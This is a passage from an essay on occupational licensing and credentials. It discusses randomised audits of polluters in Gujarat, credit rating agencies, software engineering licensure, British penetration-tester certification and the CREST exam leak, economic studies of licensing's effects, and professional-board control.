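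This is consistent with the finding that American investment advisers whose examination covered more ethics later committed less misconduct. Advisers take that examination under supervision at a test centre, so they have to learn the material. Many of the accountants' tests were taken online, at their desks, among colleagues who already had the answers. An ethics examination can probably teach people rules they didn't know if they study for it, but it seems much less able to identify those who will break the rules under pressure from an employer or a client.

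### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors paid by the firms they audit. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. So the researchers tested a reform themselves, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

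From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. The rules for auditors looked strict. Each team of four needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to requalify every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

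Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

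In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how far an auditor's readings differed from the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

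Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust and soot from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings, but fewer than a fifth of the back-check readings, were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low.

The next table covers all the pollutants together. The back-check figure for the old system comes from the study, and the others are calculated from its estimates.

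| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system thus removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the effect was at least as large when the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two groups. These firms had the same qualifications and official approval in both cases, so better auditors did not cause the change. The firms reported honestly much more often when the factory could not choose, pay or replace them and when someone might check their work.

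Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the system together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise back-check there. The parts probably depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would still attract business, and without back-checks, auditors paid a good flat fee could still take bribes.

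The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The reduction in pollution is therefore less certain than the improvement in reporting.

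Honest reports gave factories a reason to clean up because the pollution board acted on serious violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. If the board had ignored the reports, the data would probably have improved but pollution would not have fallen. Back-checks also suit pollution unusually well, since a second inspector can put the same instrument in the same chimney a week or two later. They would be harder to score for company audits, because much of an audit is judgement on which two honest accountants might differ. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme statewide.

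### Official recognition of credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Since the early 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the rating, while investors and regulators use it. In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized" agency had rated highly. It gave that status to the three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, without testing them. Other regulators then used the same status in their rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds.

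Anyone could still publish an opinion on a bond, so recognition was not a licence in the strict sense. But many buyers needed a recognised rating to satisfy the rules, which made other opinions much harder to sell. The SEC published no formal procedure for admission and mainly considered whether the market already relied on the applicant's ratings. A new agency therefore needed customers before it could be recognised, but struggled to attract them without recognition. The SEC admitted four more agencies before 2000, but mergers had reduced the number to three again by the end of that year.

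The three agencies kept their status despite poor work. All of them rated Enron as a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy. They then gave top ratings to huge quantities of securities built from American home loans. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its highest rating in 2006. Falling house prices surprised many people who had no fees at stake, so the payments can't explain every bad rating. But a study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by borrowers had more business at risk.

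In 2006 Congress let credit rating agencies apply for recognition under published criteria and set a deadline for the SEC's decision. By 2008 the SEC had recognized ten. Borrowers still chose and paid the agencies that rated them, however, and more competition can make that problem worse by giving a borrower more agencies to try for a better rating. A 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general addressed this by requiring issuers of mortgage securities to pay for an agency's first review even if they then hired another agency.

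The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by requiring regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which reduced the value of official recognition, and requiring the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch still account for more than nine in ten outstanding ratings from recognised agencies. Investors know their scales, and many private contracts still name the three agencies.

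During the debate on that act, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that, instead of the issuer, would choose the agency to rate each new security of the kind that had failed. The final law replaced this with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which has never set up such a system. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

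## Software engineers and penetration testers: credentials in fields that change quickly

Most doctors, lawyers and accountants agreed on a body of knowledge that examiners could test. Software engineers in the 1990s had no such agreement, and neither did the first penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. Methods in both fields can go out of date within a few years. In the United States, engineers tried to extend an old licence to software, but hardly anyone wanted it. In Britain, testing firms created their own credential, which the government later began using to choose who may test its sensitive systems.

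### Texas adds software to the engineering licence

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline it could license. It issued the ordinary Professional Engineer licence, which states also give to people who design bridges and chemical plants. Don Bagert was the first person to receive it for software engineering. *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012) reports that the board then licensed more than 60 others based on their experience.

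Supporters of licensing argued that software now ran aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors, and that the public had no way to tell a competent developer from an incompetent one. They blamed many failures on programmers who had never learned well-known design principles or lacked the discipline to apply them. A licensing body, they said, could require this knowledge and remove people who ignored it. Software also had no equivalent of the law that requires a licensed engineer's seal on bridge designs.

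The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and professionals, opposed licensing software engineers. Since 1993 it had worked with the IEEE Computer Society, another large professional body, to define software engineering as a profession. When the Texas board asked the two societies to help design its examination, ACM's council voted in May 1999 that licensing was premature. In June 2000 ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to the licensing campaign. White and Simons (2002) explained in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* that people would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software. The council thought nobody yet knew enough to give that assurance.

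In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson (2002) gave the fullest case against licensing. They had chaired an ACM task force on software that can endanger life. Some of their objections concerned the exams. Every candidate for the engineering licence first sat an eight-hour exam on fundamentals, including chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few computer science students had studied. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam. They had also switched entirely to multiple-choice questions after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test whether someone can build a safe system.

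Opponents' most damaging objection to licensing software engineers was that the law would have exempted nearly everyone whose mistakes could kill people. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company or the federal government, and companies write almost all safety-critical software. The licence mainly binds people who sell engineering services directly to the public or sign designs that a state agency has to approve. Many civil engineers do this kind of work, and about 40 percent of civil engineers held a licence in 2001, compared with about 10 percent of electrical engineers.

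Knight and Leveson also worried that licensing would expose software engineers to lawsuits. Courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against them because theirs was not a licensed profession. Licence holders would face such claims, along with insurance premiums that reached $50,000 a year in some professions, and juries and insurers might eventually decide what counted as good engineering. This objection partly conflicts with the previous one, since a licensing requirement that exempts nearly everyone can't expose many people to lawsuits. Supporters of licensing could also count liability as a benefit, because engineers who have to pay for negligence have a reason to be careful.

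Kennedy and Vardi, two professors at Rice University in Texas, had feared that the licence would push universities into rigid, accredited courses. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), they reported that after four years the licence had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and the only change they could name at Rice was renaming their software engineering course "software construction". They were open sceptics and relied on their own students and contacts, but the national examination later had much the same result.

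### A national examination with 81 candidates

In 2006, Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone, so applicants had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. A group of engineering bodies then persuaded the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing examinations, to add one for software. To do this, the group had to show that at least ten states would offer it.

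To decide what to test, the developers of the software engineering licensing exam emailed a survey to software professionals (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012, *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*). It asked how important various tasks and skills were to an engineer with four to six years' experience who had to protect the public. They received 323 replies from 4,386 working addresses, or about 7 percent, including 64 from people who already held an engineering licence. The committee gave the most weight, 17 percent, to working out what a system must do. Design got 14 percent, as did safety, security and privacy together. The exam had 80 multiple-choice questions in two four-hour sessions (Laplante, 2011), and IEEE Spectrum's *Licensing Software Engineers Is in the Works* reported that it would test basic knowledge rather than mastery.

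Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require the licence for some safety-related software work from 2013, and the rest to follow eventually. In an occupation with more than a million members, the examination attracted 81 candidates in its first five yearly sittings, or fewer than two a year for each of the ten states. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the examination with others that NCEES held once a year.

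| Engineering examination | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It decided in February 2018 to drop the software engineering exam, and last offered it in April 2019.

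The difficulty of the software examination doesn't explain the low numbers. In one year for which NCEES figures are available, 63 percent of first-time candidates passed it, about the same as in electrical power engineering, which had 1,608 first-time candidates. The fundamentals examination was a more serious obstacle. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, wrote that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that didn't prepare them for it. Those who could pass it could also take the computer engineering examination instead of the software one, because the two covered much of the same ground.

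Tim Miller, the NCEES director of examinations, told NSPE that few people with software degrees were taking even the first paper, and that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards weren't regulating the profession. The second point seems more important to me. By 2012 there were accredited software degrees and a dedicated examination, so the campaigners had overcome some of the obstacles that Knight and Leveson described. But Wittliff, then president of NSPE, wrote that the campaigners had never meant to change the exemption for industry. A software engineer at an aircraft manufacturer could therefore study for months, pay the fees and return to the same job.

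We can learn little from this examination's failure about whether a compulsory one would have made software safer, because there were never enough licensed software engineers to compare with unlicensed ones.

### How penetration testers qualify in Britain

CREST, a British non-profit, certifies individual penetration testers and accredits the firms they work for. Firms must meet its requirements, sign a code of conduct and pay a fee. Membership passed 400 firms in 2024, with more than 70 joining that year, according to CREST (2025).

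CREST's main examinations are practical. Candidates have to find and exploit weaknesses that the examiners have planted in a practice network. The entry-level examination, for registered testers, covers well-known flaws in common networks, applications and databases. Certified testers take a harder one in either infrastructure or web applications. To try to stop candidates from taking the contents home, CREST's terms (2021) had them hand over their computers' disks afterwards for wiping. Candidates usually got the disks back within 42 days.

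Anyone may sell penetration tests to a private company in Britain without joining CREST. For government work, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a scheme called CHECK that approves firms and testers. According to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, which Cradduck (2025) wrote for a testing firm, CHECK is compulsory for testing government and public-sector systems that hold classified data and optional for other buyers. It is therefore a licence in one part of the market and a certificate in the rest.

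To join the CHECK scheme, a firm must protect its own systems to a set standard, every tester must have a government security clearance, and at least one employee must qualify as a team leader. The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025), from a rival examining body, adds that the firm must submit two recent test reports written by its proposed leader. Neither American lawyers nor software engineers have to submit such samples of real work when they sit their examinations.

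Testers used to qualify for CHECK by passing an examination from CREST or The Cyber Scheme. In November 2024, NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced the list of approved examinations with professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders needed a title at "Principal" level or above by 31 March 2025, and team members needed the lower "Practitioner" title by March 2026. The examinations are still the technical part of the title, and holders must pass a recognised one every three years, according to CREST.

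This renewal rule partly answers one of Knight and Leveson's objections. They complained in 2002 that most states granted engineering licences for life and required no further study, so someone who had qualified in 1970 might have learned nothing since. A tester who has to break into a practice network every three years can't fall so far behind, provided the examiners keep the network current.

### What a buyer learns from the badge

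A CHECK badge gives a buyer more information than an examination certificate alone. The buyer knows that somebody on the team has recently passed a hard practical test, that the government has vetted everyone and that one named leader is accountable for the work. The leader must be a permanent employee and may not work for another CHECK firm. If the customer asks for a test that won't reveal how vulnerable the system is, the firm must object, and must record its advice in the report if the customer insists. The report must list any restrictions the customer imposed, so that later readers can see whether the testers were kept away from the weakest part of the network.

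The NCSC continues to check firms after they join the scheme. Each firm's contract with its customer must allow it to send the report to the NCSC, which gives feedback. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, told testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews. A reviewer can spot a vague report or a serious flaw that the tester has rated as minor, but can't see from the report what the tester overlooked. Finding that out would take a second team to test the same system, much as engineers returned to Gujarat's factories to repeat the pollution auditors' readings.

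### The leaked examination notes

In August 2020, files that seemed to show how to pass CREST's examinations appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the name of NCC Group, a large testing firm and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, one file contained the line "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", and another set held multiple-choice questions with answers. CREST replied that the files were mostly a member's training material, with a little examination content that CREST no longer used. NCC Group said that some of the documents were old internal training materials and that others had nothing to do with the company.

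After more files appeared, CREST suspended its two certified-tester exams for up to a month to review them, according to *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020), a Register article reposted by Vumetric. It also appointed an investigator from outside the security industry. The investigator reviewed about 400 files, found 25 that caused concern and interviewed 22 people in confidence, according to *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021).

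CREST announced in August 2021 that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had discussed the examinations improperly, and someone else had written notes based on them. CREST held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer and imposed new requirements on its security and processes, but decided that the breaches did not justify expulsion. It found no anomalies suggesting that candidates had benefited (PortSwigger, *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*, 2021). Nobody established who had posted the files. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that it knew about or condoned the breaches.

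The finding about candidates is only modestly reassuring, because a specialist firm's staff would probably pass at a high rate anyway, and a few who had seen notes in advance would be hard to pick out. Former employees had also told The Register of a wider culture of sharing examination material at the firm, according to the copy in Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021). Outsiders can't easily judge whether the inquiry answered that allegation, because CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, saying that witnesses had given information in confidence (Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021)).

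CREST's structure made suspicion more likely. The chair of its British branch, a director at NCC Group, withdrew from the investigation and later retired by rotation. The investigator was independent, but NCC Group's industry peers, elected to CREST's executive by member firms, sat on the panel that considered the report and recommended what to do. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, pointed out that all members pay the same fee, so a large firm could not buy influence that way. Even so, competitors decided the case, and they might have gone easy on a firm whose problems they shared or been hard on a rival. By contrast, when staff at accounting firms shared answers to ethics tests, outside regulators imposed fines and published the details.

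Under CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025), member firms still elect its council and supply the people who run its examinations. The policy openly acknowledges the risks, including assessors who examine co-workers or competitors, assessors who coach candidates, crib sheets, and people who repeat an examination to collect the full set of questions. It also forbids employees and assessors from criticising CREST publicly, which could discourage the people best placed to notice a problem from reporting it outside the organisation.

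### Practical and written examinations

A practical test suits penetration testing because success is easy to see. A candidate either gets into the practice network or doesn't, so examiners can mark objectively without relying on multiple-choice questions. Software engineers are harder to test this way, because a badly designed control system may run perfectly during an examination and fail years later under conditions nobody thought to test.

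But practical tests also fail to measure some skills. Candidates know that the examiners have planted weaknesses for them to find, whereas a client's system may have none, and the tester has to judge when to stop looking and how much confidence to express. Memorising commands may be enough for a familiar kind of flaw but won't help with a new one. Written questions are also a cheaper way to test some necessary knowledge, such as what the law allows a tester to do.

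The leak exposed another weakness. A practice network takes a lot of work to build, so examiners are likely to have few versions, and a description of one is worth almost as much to a candidate as an answer sheet. Suppose, as an invented example, that an examining body has four versions and assigns them at random. If a firm has questioned ten earlier candidates, the chance that its next one gets a version a colleague has already described is

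1 − (3/4)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 94 percent.

For a firm that has questioned only two, the chance is 44 percent, and an independent candidate has no colleagues to ask. Cheating on such a test therefore favours large employers. Building more versions and changing them often would help, but both cost money that has to come from fees or a public subsidy.

### Voluntary credentials and compulsory ones

The American software examination and CREST's were both optional for most people, but only CREST's became established, probably because of who buys the work. A software company employs its engineers and can watch them for years, so it learns little from a certificate of basic competence. A company that commissions a penetration test usually hires an outside firm for a short job and can't see what the testers missed, so a certificate is much more useful to it. CREST also had government help, because its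 examinations were one way into CHECK.

A rule for public buyers creates demand for credentials without banning anyone from the trade. New British firms can build a record with private clients and then use their reports to apply for CHECK. New American credit rating agencies found it much harder than these firms to win customers before they had official recognition. The rule also suits government departments because they have good reason to want their weaknesses found, whereas a company that needs a clean report to satisfy a customer might prefer a less thorough tester.

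The rule still narrows the supply. Freelancers can't lead CHECK tests, because leaders must be permanent employees. Security clearance normally requires several years' residence in Britain, which rules out many recent immigrants, however skilled. The NCSC also opens applications to firms only periodically, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*.

There is little evidence on shortages. IT Jobs Watch's *CHECK Team Leader Jobs* (2025) puts the median advertised salary at £85,000 in the six months to May 2025, up from £65,000 a year earlier. The deadline for team leaders' new titles fell within those six months, so the rise could reflect competition for qualified people. But only 12 advertisements gave a salary, and the number of permanent vacancies had fallen from 65 in the same period of 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. A shortage would normally produce more vacancies,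 unless firms had stopped advertising and were training their own staff instead.

The effect on diversity mostly has to be inferred from the rules. Retaking examinations every three years costs more for people whose employers don't pay, and those who want a title as well must submit another application. Examinations have at least become easier to get to. CREST now offers its practical tests in 80 countries, up from three, after moving them to online systems, according to *Expanding global access to cybersecurity exams with CirrusHQ and CREST*, a page by AWS, which supplies the computing. That should help candidates abroad, though they would still need clearance to work on a CHECK team.

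## Evidence across occupations on price, entry, quality and control of boards

Economists study whether a credential makes practitioners scarcer or more expensive by comparing American states, which license different occupations. These comparisons provide far larger samples than a dozen job advertisements for British penetration testers, which can't show either effect. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, and Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't.

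### Wages and employment across states

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses differences in licensing between states to estimate a 12 percent loss of surplus. The data come from a government survey of more than 600,000 workers between 2015 and 2018. Kleiner and Soltas measured the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state, and tested whether a high share went with higher pay and fewer workers. Comparing licensed and unlicensed workers directly would have been misleading, because licensed workers are older and better educated on average.

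Suppose dental assistants earn $3 an hour more in Minnesota than in Wisconsin, but workers in other occupations also earn $1 more there. The method attributes only the remaining $2 to the licence.

On this basis, licensing a whole occupation raises hourly wages by about 15 percent and cuts employment by about 29 percent. (Kleiner and Soltas read logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. Converted exactly, the fall in employment is about 25 percent.) The table shows their results from narrower comparisons.

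| Comparison | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| All states and occupations | +15% | −29% |
| States in the same region | +15% | −19% |
| Similar occupations in the same state | +14% | −8%, not clearly different from zero |

The wage result hardly changes, but the employment result looks fragile. People whom a licence keeps out of one occupation often take up a similar one, which should make the gap between similar occupations larger. The gap is instead smaller, so part of the 29 percent may reflect other differences between state economies.

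The welfare estimate relies on employment. In the model, if fewer people choose an occupation after a state licenses it, the higher wage must not have made up for the training. Workers bear about 70 percent of the estimated loss and customers bear the rest, though the customers' loss could be zero. Customers seem to value licensed work more, enough to offset about 80 percent of the price increase.

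Kleiner and Soltas admit that they don't fully understand why states differ in which occupations they license. If a state tends to license workers who are already well paid and well organised, the method will count some of their pay as an effect of the licence. Deneault and Riehl (2026), in *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?*, call it a strong assumption that these differences in law are as good as random.

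The 12 percent estimate also doesn't apply to doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licences more in occupations that more states license. They extended that trend beyond their data to occupations licensed everywhere, and estimated that licensing does more good than harm there. They also left out harm to third parties. Each year of required training would have to bring third parties a benefit worth about 8.6 percent of the occupation's surplus to cancel the estimated loss. They thought that implausible for the occupations they studied, but knew of little evidence either way.

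### Counties on either side of a border

*How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) compares whole states, and also neighbouring counties in different states, which are likely to have similar economies. Licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17 percent in the state comparison and by 27 percent in the county comparison. Both figures are larger than the 15 percent fall in examination candidates after accountancy's 150-hour rule, which made an existing licence harder to get.

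The border study counted an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half its workers there reported having a licence. This misclassifies some occupations, but using a government list of licensing agencies gave similar results. A more serious problem is that workers can move across the border. If each side has 100 electricians and a new licence on one side leads ten of its electricians to move to the other, the licensed side ends up with 18 percent fewer than its neighbour, although the total hasn't changed. The estimate may therefore overstate how many workers the country as a whole loses.

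### Home repairs bought online

Higher prices might be worth paying for better work. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of better work in data on more than a million requests from an American website where customers ask for quotes on jobs such as painting and home renovation.

Farronato and colleagues studied a site where customers hire workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, and the site added a badge to their profile once it had checked the proof, typically six days later. This let the researchers compare how often customers hired the same worker just before and just after they could see the badge. The badge made no measurable difference, whereas a first customer review increased hiring immediately. Some customers may have assumed that every worker had a licence. In a separate survey of people who had bought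 home services, 61 percent were sure that their worker had one, but most of those found out only when they signed the contract.

A licensing law could still protect customers who ignore badges, by removing bad workers before they can bid. The researchers tested this by comparing states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Under stricter rules, fewer workers bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

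Customer ratings are a poor measure of the harms that best justify a licence. A customer can tell whether an electrician was punctual, but not whether the wiring will start a fire in five years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they may have too little data to detect very rare but serious mistakes.

If strict licensing halved the rate of dangerous faults from one job in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the average customer rating would improve by only 0.0002 stars, even if every customer with a fault gave one star instead of five. Researchers counting faults directly would need about 470,000 jobs under each set of rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and someone would have to find and record every fault. Researchers could detect the benefit of licensing midwives partly because deaths in childbirth were common at the time and officials recorded them.

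### What happens when teachers' requirements change

Teaching offers better data on quality because pupils take tests every year, and researchers can estimate how much each teacher adds to their scores. American public school teachers also need a licence, usually called a certificate.

*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) explains why a study of average quality might find no effect from licensing. Strict requirements can put off strong candidates as well as weak ones, as relicensing seems to have done with Soviet doctors in Israel. The average can then stay the same even though the worst teachers are better and the best are worse.

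The researchers recorded 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007. They measured a teacher's quality by the average admission-test score at the college the teacher attended. When a state's rules became stricter by one standard deviation, quality at the tenth percentile of secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations. They found no clear change in average quality or among the best secondary school teachers, and none among elementary school teachers. The improvement came from requirements to take academic courses rather than from tests. This is decent evidence that a licence can keep out some of the weakest candidates, although a selective college is only a rough guide to how well someone teaches.

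Another obstacle is that researchers cannot observe how well people who fail a licensing examination would have done the job. Deneault, Riehl and Zou (2026), in *Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams*, partly overcame this by studying a change in Texas. In 2010 the state replaced its examination for teaching up to grade 4 with one that also covered grades 5 and 6. First-attempt pass rates fell from 94 to 77 percent among white candidates and from 68 to 45 percent among minority candidates, mainly Black and Hispanic. Judged by their pupils' test scores, teachers who passed the new examination were about as good as those who had passed the old one, though they should have been better if the harder examination had screened out bad teachers.

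Texas had also made teacher training much easier a decade earlier by dropping compulsory practice teaching and letting for-profit companies run courses. Deneault and Riehl estimate that this increased the number of certified teachers per head by about 40 percent relative to other states. Teachers from the new courses raised test scores by 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations less than other certified teachers. But they often took jobs that schools would otherwise have given to uncertified teachers, who raised mathematics scores by up to 0.1 standard deviations less than they did.

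If a district uses graduates of the new courses to replace 50 conventionally trained teachers, at a loss of 0.02 each, and ten uncertified teachers, at a gain of 0.1 each, the effects cancel out. Deneault and Riehl found a net effect on pupils close to zero, though they couldn't rule out a moderate loss. They suggest that many studies of licensing may find no effect on quality because of similar offsets, since people who can't get a licensed worker use an unlicensed one.

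Other recent work on teachers also suggests that strict tests reduce supply. *Teacher Shortages* (Law and Marks, 2026) found that states with larger increases in testing standards issued fewer new licences and later reported more shortages. *Occupational Licensing in US Public Schools* (Chung and Zou) studied the edTPA, which assesses candidates' practical teaching. It found that new teachers who had completed the edTPA felt less prepared, and that some districts filled gaps with teachers on temporary licences.

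### Whom licences exclude and whom they help

The harder Texas examination hurt minority candidates most, and differences in teaching don't seem to explain this. Among people who would have passed the old version, minority candidates were 14.6 percentage points less likely to pass the new one than white candidates who were equally good at raising mathematics scores. Deneault and colleagues compared candidates just below and just above the pass mark for Texas teaching certificates, and found that narrowly failing cost minority candidates $12,200 in earnings over ten years, compared with $7,800 for white candidates. Most of those who narrowly failed eventually passed, but they started teaching later.

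Licensing laws also exclude many people with criminal records. Blair and Chung used an American Bar Association database of 16,343 legal restrictions on former offenders seeking occupational licences. Black men are more likely than other groups to have a record, so these rules exclude a larger share of them, but the rules can also help Black men who have no record.

Suppose an employer would pay $20 an hour to a worker without a criminal record and $10 to one with a record, but can't tell them apart. If 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of another have records, the employer offers members of the first group $17 and members of the second $19. If nobody with a record can get a licence, the employer will pay every licence holder $20, which is $3 more for those in the first group and $1 more for those in the second.

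In *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*, Blair and Chung (2025) found that licences raised Black men's wages most in occupations that barred people with felony convictions, particularly at small businesses and in states that stop employers asking about criminal records on application forms. In a theoretical paper, *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination*, Blair and Chung (2020) argue more generally that when a licence is harder for one group to obtain, it is stronger evidence about the members of that group who obtain it.

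Higher pay for licence-holders doesn't show that a group as a whole gains, because it leaves out members who never get a licence. In Blair and Chung's comparison of whole states, licensing reduced the number of Black men in an occupation by 19 percent, but it had no clear effect in their much smaller sample near state borders. An optional certificate with a background check could give employers the same information as a licence without barring anyone from the work.

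### The dentists of North Carolina

The United States has more than 1,500 licensing boards, and most of their members are volunteers from the occupations they regulate. A dispute in North Carolina shows how this can go wrong. Dentists there were selling tooth whitening when salons and shops began to offer it for less. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries.

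Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling its members' competitors and related businesses to stop and warning them of criminal liability, according to Midpage (2015). The competitors left the market. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, then brought a case against the board.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, the board argued that it was exempt from antitrust law because it was a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) disagreed. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to overturn them and not compete in the market itself. The Court left much of the detail open, as vLex notes. Three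 justices dissented, arguing that being a state agency was enough to exempt the board (Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine*).

The ruling still allows boards of practitioners. A state can supervise its board, give outsiders a majority on it, or leave it open to antitrust lawsuits.

Boards have a serious argument for keeping practitioners in charge. Another dentist can judge whether a patient lost a tooth through carelessness or bad luck, but a civil servant would need a dentist's advice. At the oral argument, Justice Stephen Breyer said he would rather have brain surgeons than bureaucrats decide who may practise brain surgery, though he later joined the majority. Practitioners also serve for little or no pay, and the threat of lawsuits might discourage them from serving. The argument for practitioner control is strong when a board is judging a colleague's treatment of a patient, but much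 weaker when it is deciding whether a salon may compete with its members.

### Inside the board meetings

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, studied the ordinary business of licensing boards, about which antitrust cases reveal little. She attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*. Professionals often describe self-regulation as a "grand bargain", in which the state leaves them alone and they protect the public in return. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth argues that the public gets a poor deal. She found boards that created needless barriers to work and protected people poorly from harmful practitioners.

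Her book opens with Omar Mahmoud, an Arabic-speaking immigrant and army veteran who had been a barber for more than thirty years before he moved to Tennessee. The state offered its barber exam only in English, the board refused him an interpreter, and he failed twice. When he asked for help, a board member suggested that he "test, like, eight more times and then come back" (Minding the Campus, *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny*, 2025). The board voted unanimously to deny him a licence. A barber may need enough English to read the warning on a bottle of disinfectant, but a short reading test would have been enough to check that.

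Allensworth did much of her observation in Tennessee, and books tend to feature the most striking cases, so hers can't establish how often boards behave like this. It does show how board members reason when they make decisions, which wage data can't. Its criticism of how boards discipline practitioners also fits the record of the state medical boards.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Some states use sunrise reviews to prevent unnecessary licences. A group that wants its occupation licensed has to show that unlicensed work harms the public, and officials consider whether a milder requirement, such as registration or inspection, would be enough. Reviewers often advise against a licence, but legislators can ignore them.

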